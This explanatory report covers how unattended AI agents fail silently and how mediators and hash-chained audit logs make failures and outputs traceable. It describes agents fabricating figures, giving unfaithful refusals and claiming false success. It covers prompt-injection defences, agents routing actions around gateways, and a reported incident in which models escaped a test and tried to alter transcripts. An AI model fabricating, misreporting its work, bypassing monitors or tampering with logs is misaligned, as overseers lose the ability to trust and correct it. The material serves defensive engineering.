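# Making AI agent failures visible and outputs traceable to their sources

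## How an agent run works and where it can fail unseen

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool, such as a database query or a web search. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it gives an answer or stops. Engineers call this software the harness.

Many agents now run unattended on a schedule. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that run a saved instruction every night or every week, even while the customer's laptop is closed. One suggested use is to sort a team's new bug reports overnight and post a summary before the day starts. The person receiving the result sees only a finished message, or no message, and has to judge from that whether the run failed and where its output came from.

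### One run from start to finish

Suppose a wholesale company has an agent that sends its sales director the previous week's sales total every Monday at 07:00. This run has the same parts as an ordinary agent run.

A scheduler, a small program that compares the clock with a list of jobs, starts the run. In OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)*, the manual for one agent program's scheduler, a seven o'clock job consists of a time code and a plain English instruction to summarize overnight updates. The wholesaler's job also consists of a time code, for Mondays at seven, and an instruction to add up last week's orders and send the total.

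The harness then builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the saved instruction, and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is only text. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, defines a format for tool calls (*Tools*, 2026). Each call contains the tool's name and its arguments, here perhaps "list_orders" with the first and last day of the week. The model has no direct access to the order database, so the harness has the query run, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model.

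*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) puts these steps into notation. Given a question *q* and a system prompt *s*, the model writes a call *c*, and the tool returns a result *z*. The model then produces its answer *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. The order book itself is not an input to that last step. If *z* leaves something out, the model has to notice the gap from *z* alone or make another call.

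The harness ends the loop when the model writes a message with no tool call, whether the total is right or wrong. Bolin describes the work at that point as complete "from the agent's perspective", but nobody has compared the total with the order book.

The last step is delivery by email or chat. In OpenClaw, the scheduler can send the final text, or the model can send it during the run by calling a messaging tool.

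### Four ways for the Monday report to fail unseen

A scheduled job may never start. For example, Anthropic's desktop scheduler skips a run if the laptop is asleep and catches up after it wakes. Prompt instructions and checks inside the agent loop can't detect the missed run, because no model has run. Someone or something outside the agent has to check that the expected message arrived.

On another Monday the job runs, but the order database returns only some of the rows, with a success status. Say the company took 200 orders last week, worth $48,750, and the database returns the first 100, worth $32,000. (The two sums come from an example in Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, where a truncated read gave an agent half the rows it needed.) Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*,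 found public research databases that send fewer records than requested and give no error. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Ye and Dang (2026) point out in *SilentProbe* that an agent cannot tell a query that matched no records from one that the server partly discarded. Both replies arrive with HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success.

Then the agent writes "Total sales last week: $32,000." This is a separate failure, because the agent could have asked for the next page after seeing a suspiciously round 100 rows, or correctly described the sum as the total for the first 100 orders. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, call this step silent amplification, in which a limitation that was fairly harmless at the service becomes a false claim once the agent treats the part as the whole. Kaynar and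 colleagues call the step just before it silent ingestion, when the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact without retrying or flagging a problem.

Finally, the agent may compute the right total but the message may not arrive, for example because the chat channel has lost its settings. OpenClaw records execution and delivery separately, so a run can have the status "ok" even though delivery failed and the report remains unread in the run history. To the sales director, this looks the same as the Monday when the job never started, but here the report already exists, so somebody only has to fix the channel and forward it.

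### Why an agent carries on past an error

A conventional script for the same job would often have stopped. When a program meets an error it cannot handle, it raises an exception, and unless its code catches the exception, the program ends with a nonzero exit code. Schedulers act on such codes. OpenClaw, for example, marks an ordinary command that exits this way as an error and can notify someone.

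Agent software breaks this chain on purpose. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes how the standard's software library catches any exception a tool throws and converts it into a normal result. The result carries the flag "isError: true" and the exception's message as text for the model to read, so the model can try to recover. In the documentation's example, a model asks for a note that does not exist, receives a text that names the one that does, and tries again with the right name, where a script would have stopped. But because the exception no longer halts anything, what happens next depends on what the model writes. It may write a second request, an admission that the data is unavailable, or a number that the tool did not return.

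A model also accepts input that would stop a script. Code that expects a number and receives the sentence "Service under maintenance" usually crashes when it tries to do arithmetic on it, and the crash acts as an unintended safeguard by exposing the failure. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes add-on components for agents, gives this sentence as an example of what services send under a success code, and notes that agents often mistake it for a correct final answer.

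Ordinary software can also fail unseen. A script that adds up one page of orders and never requests the second will also send out a total of $32,000 every week, without raising an error. Ordinary software is good at stopping when something reports an error, but when nothing does, its only advantage over an agent is that a programmer who finds the missing page can fix the script once and the fix will hold.

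A run's overall status can hide the same problem. Anthropic warns users of its cloud scheduler that "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and work the agent could not complete show up only in the run's transcript.

### Names for the failures

Five terms separate what the tool returned from what the agent then claimed.

| Term | Meaning | On a Monday |
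|---|---|---|
| Signalled failure | A tool failure that the response itself declares, by an error status or message | The order database returns "timed out", marked as an error |
| Silent failure | A tool response that looks successful but does not answer the request | The database returns 100 of the 200 orders, marked as a success |
| Fabrication | An answer that asserts a value the tool results do not support | "Total sales last week: $32,000" |
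| Honest failure | An answer that says the result could not be obtained | "I could not retrieve all of last week's orders, so I have no total" |
| False success | A claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows otherwise | "I have emailed the report", when the mail server holds no such email |

Researchers define silent failure differently. The table uses Dip and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the tool's response. Singh and colleagues also require that nobody has adequately disclosed the limitation to the downstream agent or user. If an agent notices the missing orders and mentions them, it has prevented a silent failure under Singh and colleagues' definition, but under Dip and colleagues' definition the failure has already happened and the agent has handled it well. Dip and colleagues' definition is more useful for engineering because it separates the tool's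 fault from the agent's conduct. The two are related, though. In one set of tests by Sethi and colleagues, agents gave no dishonest answers when the tool declared its error, but the rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3% for one kind of silent failure.

Sethi and colleagues count as fabrication not only invented content but also cases where the agent passes on corrupted content as if it were the answer, or reads missing data as zero. "Sales last week were $0" would qualify if the database had returned an empty field. The $32,000 is a harder case because every dollar of it comes from a row the agent did receive. The unsupported claim is that these are all the rows, and a check that only looks for the figure's origin in the tool results can easily miss that.

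Besides fabricating an answer or honestly reporting a failure, an agent can hedge ("about $32,000, though the data may be incomplete") or decline for a false reason. For example, it might say it lacks permission to see sales data when the database had timed out. Sethi and colleagues call this an unfaithful refusal and count it as dishonest, along with fabrication. A director who believed it would request access rights when she only needed to have the agent try again.

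A false success is an agent's false claim that it completed an action. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, when the airline's database has no record of it. A checker can catch a fabricated total by comparing the answer with what the tools returned, but to catch a false success it has to look at the system the agent was supposed to change.

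### Three readers and two questions

An error can be reported to the model, the operator and the user, and the useful information is different for each. The model receives the error during the run and can act on it immediately, so a message like "database locked, try again in 30 seconds" is useful. The operator, who keeps the system working, needs to know that the database has locked at seven o'clock three Mondays in a row, and needs the record of each run. The user, here the sales director, can't do anything about a locked database, but she needs to know that there is no total yet and when to expect one.

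The Model Context Protocol documentation advises programmers to choose the type of error by who should receive it. A failure that the model can recover from goes into a tool result. A fault in the surrounding program's request goes back to that program, and the model never sees it. Neither route leads to the director, who hears of a tool error only if the model mentions it in its answer or someone has built another way to notify her. A silent failure stays hidden from the model, the program and the director until a check detects and reports it.

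Even when nothing has failed, someone may need to know where an output came from. Suppose the message correctly gives the figure as $48,750. The director may still want to know which dates the query covered and whether the sum includes cancelled orders. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, notes that a correct answer does not reveal which evidence supported it. The trace, the step-by-step record of one run, is the raw material for finding out. Provenance is the set of recorded links from an output back to the inputs, tool results and steps that produced it. An audit log is a record of an agent's actions that an organisation keeps so that someone else can check them later.

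Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an answer from what supports it. If the agent had stored a note that last week was quiet, it might accept a low total without checking it. The note would then be part of the answer's history, but not evidence for the total. An answer with good provenance can still be wrong, as the $32,000 total is, even though it traces back perfectly to 100 real orders.

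### What kinds of evidence there are

Design and formal arguments can show what a check or a log guarantees for any model, as long as their assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often things go wrong. Fault-injection experiments are better for linking a behaviour to its cause. Kaynar and colleagues, for example, deliberately broke tools by truncating results, locking databases and withdrawing file permissions, in tasks whose right answers they knew. But the experimenter decides how often the tools break, so the failure rate in such a study is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

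Audits of real services show how common the traps are. Ye and Dang sent one live service four versions of a query that differed only in the spelling and format of its parameters, and compared the counts it returned. Such an audit doesn't test what an agent would do with the replies. Controlled trials test remedies by giving agents the same tasks with and without one, as Dip and colleagues did with a harness that withholds suspect results. These trials can show whether the remedy caused an improvement, at least for the faults they include.

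Studies of recorded runs cover failures that no experimenter planted. Advani examined 9,876 runs from a public test of customer-service agents, which used simulated customers and checked the final state of a database to see whether each task was really done. For failures caused by sleeping laptops and lost messages, the best source is reports from deployed systems, although these seldom include a count of the runs that went well. Studies of users are needed to find out whether the director would read a warning and whether she would still trust a correct total the week after.

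## Design arguments for checking every tool call outside the model

Because the harness executes every tool call, ordinary code already sits between the model and everything the model can affect. Mediation builds on this by routing every tool call and every result through a component outside the model that can check, change, refuse or record it. A rule in the mediator's code applies to every call that reaches the mediator, even when the model would not have followed the same rule in its prompt.

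Most of the people who have built components to check tool calls outside the model were mainly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page and the agent obeys them. Only some of their checks help with failures that involve no attacker, such as a database that returns only half the orders.

### What a reference monitor requires

The idea is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, outlined a "reference validation mechanism" that would check programs' attempts to reach data. Engineers now call such a component a reference monitor and require that it run on every access, that the programs it controls be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough to verify.

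In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand for a check on every access into a general principle, complete mediation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it means designers should distrust any plan to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule permits it. They preferred this default because a faulty permission rule blocks a legitimate user, who soon complains, while a faulty prohibition lets someone through, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

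An agent harness can check every access when its tools are narrow. For example, nothing reads the wholesaler's order database until the harness runs "list_orders". The harness can't check every access made through a command line, because one approved call starts a program that can open files and contact other machines without going through the harness again. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims complete mediation for ARM, a proxy that passes Model Context Protocol calls between the model and its tools. This claim depends on ARM being deployed as the only route to the tool server.

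Where the checking code runs determines whether the agent can change it. If the agent can edit files on the machine that holds the harness, it can also edit the rules, perhaps while trying to fix what looks like a configuration error. ARM runs in a separate process for this reason.

A whole harness is usually too large to verify, since it also builds prompts, manages the conversation and delivers output. The part that decides whether a call may run can be much smaller. *Agenra* (2026) puts that part into a compiled core written in Lean, a language that lets programmers attach machine-checked proofs to their code, although users still have to trust the compiler. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted small mechanisms because ordinary use does not exercise the forbidden paths, so someone has to read the code line by line to find flaws in them.

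A harness can therefore meet all three requirements for narrow tools if the checking code is separate and the agent can't reach it. But if the agent has an unrestricted command line, checking tool calls leaves much of what it does unchecked.

### One call through the mediator

Suppose the wholesaler's agent requests the orders from November 23 to 29 on Monday, November 30, 2026. A full mediator would handle the call in eight steps. Each published design covers only some of them.

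1. Validate the arguments against the tool's schema, which lists the arguments and the form each must take. A request for orders up to "November 31" fails here, before anything has run.
2. Check authority: whether this job may read orders at all, and for these dates.
3. Attach an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. Reading the orders twice does no harm, so the key matters later, when the agent emails the total.
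4. Execute the call with a timeout, a limit on how long to wait for a reply.
5. Classify the outcome. The database may have answered, declared an error or sent nothing before the timeout.
6. Check a postcondition, a condition that the result has to satisfy. Here the number of rows should equal a count that the mediator requests separately.
7. Record the call, the decision and the outcome. A careful mediator also writes an entry before step 4, because a crash at the wrong moment would otherwise leave an action with no record.
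8. Return a typed result, meaning one with fixed fields that both the model and other programs can read.

On the Monday when the database sent 100 of the 200 orders, the typed result might look like this:

```
{
  "status": "partial",
  "error_type": "incomplete_result",
  "retryable": false,
  "next_step": "request page 2",
  "completeness": { "returned": 100, "expected": 200 },
  "data": [ ...100 orders... ]
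}
```

The mediator has added the fact that 100 more orders exist. It marks the call as not retryable because the same request would return the same 100 rows.

The completeness field must allow for "unknown", because some services don't report a total. If the mediator receives 100 rows and has no total to compare them with, it should leave "expected" empty. A field that allowed only "complete" and "incomplete" would push programmers to guess, and they would likely choose "complete" because it keeps the job running.

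A model that receives a typed result could still write "$32,000" without mentioning the gap. But the harness can read the same fields and, without involving the model, withhold the rows until the agent has fetched the rest or put a warning at the top of the director's email.

### When to try again

Some failures go away if the harness waits and repeats the call. AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* warns against using a single retry policy for all tools. It recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that many clients don't retry at once. It also recommends that the software stop calling a tool that keeps failing. For example, if half the calls to a tool fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, the software stops calling it and tests it again after 30 seconds.

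The policy also has to depend on what went wrong and on whether the call changes anything:

| Outcome | Reading last week's orders | Sending an email or a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid arguments | Return the error so the model can correct the call | Same |
| No authority | Do not retry; tell the operator | Same |
| Tool busy or locked, declared before it acted | Wait and retry | Wait and retry |
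| Timeout or lost connection | Retry | Look up whether the action happened, or retry with the same idempotency key |
| Permanent error, such as a closed account | Stop and report | Same |
| Success code, but something is missing | Request the missing part | Look up whether the action happened; do not simply repeat it |

A timeout on a payment is dangerous because the payment may already have gone through. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $5,000, and the bank pays, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness gets the same timeout as if the payment had never happened, and retrying without checking pays the supplier twice. If both requests carry the same idempotency key, a bank that stores such keys recognises the second request and returns the result of the first.

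The mediator has to create the idempotency key, because a model that retries a payment writes a new call. If each call got a new key, both payments would go through. A key based only on the payee and the amount would merge two separate $5,000 invoices from the same payee into one payment. A key built from the job, the date and the invoice number avoids both problems. If a service ignores the keys, the mediator has to look up whether the action took effect, or ask a person.

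AWS also advises building fallback chains, in which a second tool takes over when the first fails. This is sensible for reading data, but for a payment, a fallback after a timeout is another blind retry. It is worse than retrying with the first provider because the second has no record of the key sent to the first.

### Deciding whether a call may run

Three designs concentrate on step 2, the check on authority. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow "send_email" only when the recipient is the sales director. The software applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It then returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

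Writing such rules by hand for every task is tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent checks these changes outside the model, using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new rules. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the software applies a new policy *P′* automatically only when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, that is, when it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval, so even if a planted instruction fools the model that drafts the rules, it cannot by itself widen the agent's permissions.

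On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions to divert agents from office, travel and banking tasks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver's guarantee contributed nothing to that figure, because the experimenters automatically approved every update that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. Most of the reduction came from the first draft of the rules, which cut the rate to 2.5% with updates switched off. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first draft and each widening, no attack succeeded.

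*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the decision whether to allow a tool call to a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Each user's message carries a signature made with that user's secret key, and each tool call must cite the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether the user's role may call the tool, whether the arguments stay within limits on file paths, web addresses and recipients, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit. It returns a refusal as a protocol error, so the agent's software cannot mistake it for a result.

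A scheduled job fits this scheme awkwardly, because no person sends a message when it starts at 07:00. The gateway accepts system identities, so the scheduler could sign the instruction with its own key. The signature would prove that the scheduler started the job, but it would be little evidence that anyone still wants the report.

Strict rules can block legitimate actions, as Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks shows. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and success on tasks without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Neither model had let an attack succeed even without the gateway, so, as Kodathala acknowledges, the gateway reduced task success in this test without any measurable benefit. The sample was small, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition.

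Progent and aiAuthZ mainly check an argument's value. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also tracks where the value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model handles untrusted content such as emails and, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

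*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the policy for "send_email" requires a trusted subject and body but allows the recipient's address to come from an untrusted email. A formal proof shows that, for any model, no change to the untrusted email could have altered the subject or body of a message that passes the check.

Untrusted data can still decide which part of the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a violation, because the plan already contained both branches. But it matters a good deal for unwatched jobs. If the Monday plan includes a branch for weeks without sales and the database wrongly returns nothing, the agent takes that branch even though every tag is valid.

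A value from a trusted source can still be wrong for the call, such as the real address of the wrong colleague. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran 50 attacks with trusted arguments that the user had not authorised. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through. A CaMeL-style check blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. Their mediator, which also compares each sensitive argument with a statement of the user's intent, blocked all 50 attacks.

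### Deciding whether to accept a result

All of these authority checks would pass the wrong Monday total, because the job is allowed to read orders, the dates are right, the figure comes from the company's own database, and the email goes to the director. Catching the missing rows requires checking the result itself.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool *t* a contract with a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*, written {*P*} *t* {*Q*} in Tony Hoare's 1969 notation for proving programs correct. The software keeps a store of trusted facts, *S*, and runs the tool only if *S* satisfies *P*. It adds the result *r* to the store only if *r* is well formed and *S* and *r* together satisfy *Q*. Otherwise it discards *r*. Every tool result in the store has therefore passed its check. On a benchmark of real tool servers, the checks rejected 29.4% of calls, including 6.3%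 for replies with a success code and no content.

The guarantee's value depends on *Q*, and the paper's own examples show how easy it is to write a flawed contract. One postcondition, for a video search, requires a list of results in which every video has a title and an address. An empty list satisfies that condition because it contains no video that lacks either, and a list missing half the results would also pass. The same kind of contract for "list_orders" would accept 100 well-formed orders whether or not the list was complete.

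In another example, the software makes the opposite error and rejects an adequate answer. A user asks about the weather in New York, and the first tool returns that it is sunny and 72 degrees. The software rejects this because it lacks a humidity reading, which the user had not asked for, and calls a second weather service. The extra call wastes little, but the software follows the same procedure for tools that take actions. It marks the first tool as failed and runs the next candidate without undoing what the first one did. If a payment tool paid the supplier but left a field out of its confirmation, the next tool could pay the supplier again.

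The contracts also do not cover the final answer. The model writes this answer from a summary of the store, and the procedure returns it without comparing the two.

### Calls that never reach the mediator

Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in file, web and command-line tools switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Shi and colleagues report the same gap in the version of Progent that runs as a proxy in front of an existing agent. A version that developers build into the agent's code also covers the built-in tools. Anderson warned in 1972 that retrofitting had little chance of making a system secure.

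Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is an automated check that scans the agent's settings and fails if overlapping tools are still on. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps every password and access key on the gateway, which inserts them into a call only after approving it, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credentials.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) places the check at a lower level, using a monitor that intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. The monitor therefore covers whatever a command does after the harness has approved it. However, a system call reveals little about its purpose, so when no preset rule covers a request, a language model judges whether it is necessary and safe. The software reuses that judgment for the rest of the run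 and sometimes extends a permission to everything inside a folder. Reusing judgments saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to distrust that shortcut. The design also relies on a language model, which nobody can verify line by line.

At either level, a mediator handles only actions that the agent attempts. If the agent writes "I have emailed the report" without calling the email tool, there is no request to check. For this reason, Kodathala puts invented tool results outside the scope of aiAuthZ.

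### Rules that miss the meaning

A mediator can compare values with rules, but someone has to write the rules, and the values may be false. *Agenra* gives the example of a company directory that an attacker has altered. The monitor looks up the recipient as its rule requires and approves a message to the wrong address. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy, and its machine-checked proofs do not help with this, though a separate check of the finished task may reveal the omission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and do not cover the text the agent writes. Shi and colleagues agree that the text is not covered and leave it to other defences.

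This is less damaging for the Monday report than it sounds. A rule about form can't establish whether $32,000 is a plausible weekly figure for this company, but counting the rows requires no judgment. But someone has to foresee that rows might go missing, and the database has to provide a count that isn't affected by the same fault.

### Delay and downtime

The checks take almost no time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the call to the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The figure for decisions covers only evaluating the rules. A gateway on another machine also adds a trip across the network to every call, and a postcondition that counts rows requires a second query. For a rival design that looks up its rules in a cloud registry, Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds, which is still small compared with the model's time.

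Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer. In the AgentDojo tests of Progent, only 6% of the proposed rule changes needed approval, a light burden for someone at a desk. But at seven in the morning nobody may be there, and the job must either wait or go on without the permission.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds outgoing effects, such as emails, and checks them before release while the agent keeps working. The paper argues that this adds less overhead than stopping at every step when violations are rare. However, it also creates a new way for the agent to report false success, since it may say an email was sent while the monitor is still holding it. The design therefore requires the monitor to tell the agent about each refusal. If the run has already ended, that message has to go to the operator.

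If one component handles every tool call, its failure can stop them all. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, partly because a mistake in one can harm everyone who depends on it. Keeping the shared part small and verified, as in *Agenra*, makes such mistakes less likely, but the machine it runs on can still fail.

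The operator has to decide beforehand what the harness does when the mediator is down. If it executes calls unchecked, scheduled reports still arrive on time and nobody learns that the checks are off. If it refuses them, as fail-safe defaults require, every scheduled job in the company may fail at once, but people will notice, especially if the alert to the operator doesn't depend on the same mediator.

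## Formal arguments and tests on what an audit log can prove

A mediator that handles every tool call can also log each one. If the sales director questions a Monday total weeks later, investigators will have little besides that log, because nobody watched the run. They can use cryptography to verify that nobody has changed the entries since, but not that the software recorded everything the agent did. Much of the recent work on agent logs addresses this limitation.

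### What an entry should contain

The entry for the call that fetched last week's orders might look like this:

```
{
  "sequence": 1,
  "time": "2026-11-30T07:00:04Z",
  "correlation_id": "weekly-sales-2026-11-30-01",
  "actor": "sales-report-agent",
  "authority": "grant g-17 (read orders)",
  "tool": "list_orders",
  "arguments": { "from": "2026-11-23", "to": "2026-11-29", "page": 1 },
  "result_digest": "sha256:...",
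  "model_version": "...",
  "configuration_version": "..."
}
```

The entry needs the arguments in full, because the director can't tell from "list_orders, success" alone which dates the total covers or that the agent stopped after page 1. The authority field names the permission under which the call ran, so an investigator can look it up in the system that issued it. The correlation identifier should also appear in the database's own log, so that the investigator can match the two entries. Companies often change models and settings, so without the version fields nobody could tell whether the agent that made the mistake is the one running now.

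The result digest is a hash, a short string that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An auditor who has the stored reply can use the digest to confirm that it is the reply the agent received. But the auditor can't tell from the digest alone that the reply held only 100 rows, so someone has to keep the reply too.

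*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, along with the rules used to check it, the person who approved it and the documents the agent had retrieved. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, because reasoning traces differ between providers and versions, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging them.

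Software also has to put each entry into one fixed form, byte for byte, before hashing it. Two programs can write the same record differently, for example by listing "to" before "from", and the hashes will then differ even though nobody changed the content. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore counts the choice of a fixed form as part of a log's security.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

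A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. The audit log in Kodathala's gateway computes the hash of entry *i* as

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *i* ‖ *rᵢ*)

where *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the previous entry, *i* is the sequence number, *rᵢ* is the record, ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and H is SHA-256. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

SHA-256 takes too much work to compute by hand, but a toy function shows the mechanism. Each record is a single number, and its hash is the last three digits of 37 × (previous hash) + (sequence number) + (record), starting from zero. The agent makes three calls on the Monday with the missing orders. Later, someone changes the row count in the first entry from 100 to 200 to hide the problem.

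| Entry | Record | Hash written on Monday | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "list_orders" returned 100 rows | 101 | 201 |
| 2 | The adding tool returned 32,000 | 739 | 439 |
| 3 | "send_email" went to 1 recipient | 347 | 247 |

If the editor changes only the row count, a verifier who recomputes the first hash gets 201 where the log has 101. If the editor corrects that hash as well, the hash in entry 2 no longer matches, because 37 × 201 + 2 + 32,000 ends in 439 and the log has 739. Correcting entry 2 breaks entry 3, but once the editor corrects entry 3 too, the verifier finds nothing wrong. The same procedure works with SHA-256, and a computer can do it in moments because the formula contains no secret.

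The only remaining evidence is that the latest hash used to be 347. If someone holds a copy of that number that the editor can't change, the rewritten log won't match it. Engineers call this anchoring. Kodathala's gateway exposes its latest hash so that the operator can store it elsewhere, for example in cloud storage that locks files against changes. The wholesaler could print the hash at the foot of the Monday email, as long as the people who can edit the log can't also edit the director's mailbox. An anchor also reveals whether the last entry has been deleted. Without one, deleting entry 3 leaves a two-entry chain that still passes verification.

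Agents may edit the log themselves. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of an isolated security test and reached other companies' systems. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts that could serve as evidence. An anchor outside the agents' reach would have made it harder to rewrite anything anchored before the tampering.

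An anchor shows that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it. Brömme points out that a compromised logging program could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The substitute would then pass every later check.

### What the protection costs and what it catches

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. A plain log revealed none of the tampering. A hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed those at the final event, because there is no later event to check it against.

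Sealing the events in batches of 100 closed that gap. For each batch, the recorder builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, the operator has to reveal only seven other hashes. The recorder also chains the batches together, which makes a missing batch detectable.

Another way to cheat is to show different versions of the log to different people. Each version can be a valid chain, so no one can detect this from their own copy alone. Only the configuration that anchored the batches on a public blockchain exposed the cheating, and it did so in all ten attempts.

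With full protection, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it sealed a batch. From 100 test transactions, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that anchoring would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the events were synthetic, and the check against real agent runs covered only 38.

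Few companies need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a public chain is worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record keeper. The timing of the anchor matters more for the wholesaler, because anyone who takes over the machine can still rewrite whatever it recorded since the last anchor. The study assumes one event per second, which fills a batch of 100 in under two minutes. A weekly job with three calls would take about eight months to fill a batch, so it should seal its batch after every run.

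The structured fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a query on the right field returned just that entry. The experimenters planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident might gain less.

The recorder protects only the events that reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not a goal, since an agent that acts through another route leaves no record of that action in the log.

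### When records can settle a claim

Financial auditors check separately whether the recorded transactions happened and whether the books include every transaction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to companies' claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". No log can show whether that claim is true until the auditor and the operator specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

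An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action in its scope and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao constructs a case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's sentence becomes a longer claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email was covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant had to name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person had to approve it before the email went out. Three logs are relevant to the claim: the agent's own, the authorization server's list of grants,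 and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which switch on an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the server shows a prior approval | That email complied; the rest of March is still open |
| An email to press@example.net has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log holds no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
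| Another email has no grant in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

The lost server log is the easiest of these to misjudge. An auditor who sees no grant might report a violation, but the grant may have existed and been lost with the log. Zhao recommends reporting the missing log as a separate fault.

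### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Zhao's central argument rests on a lemma about rules for reaching verdicts on claims from records. A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. If a claim is true in one possible history and false in another, and both histories leave exactly the same records for the rule to read, a sound rule must return "undecidable".

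The proof is that the rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both histories. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true.

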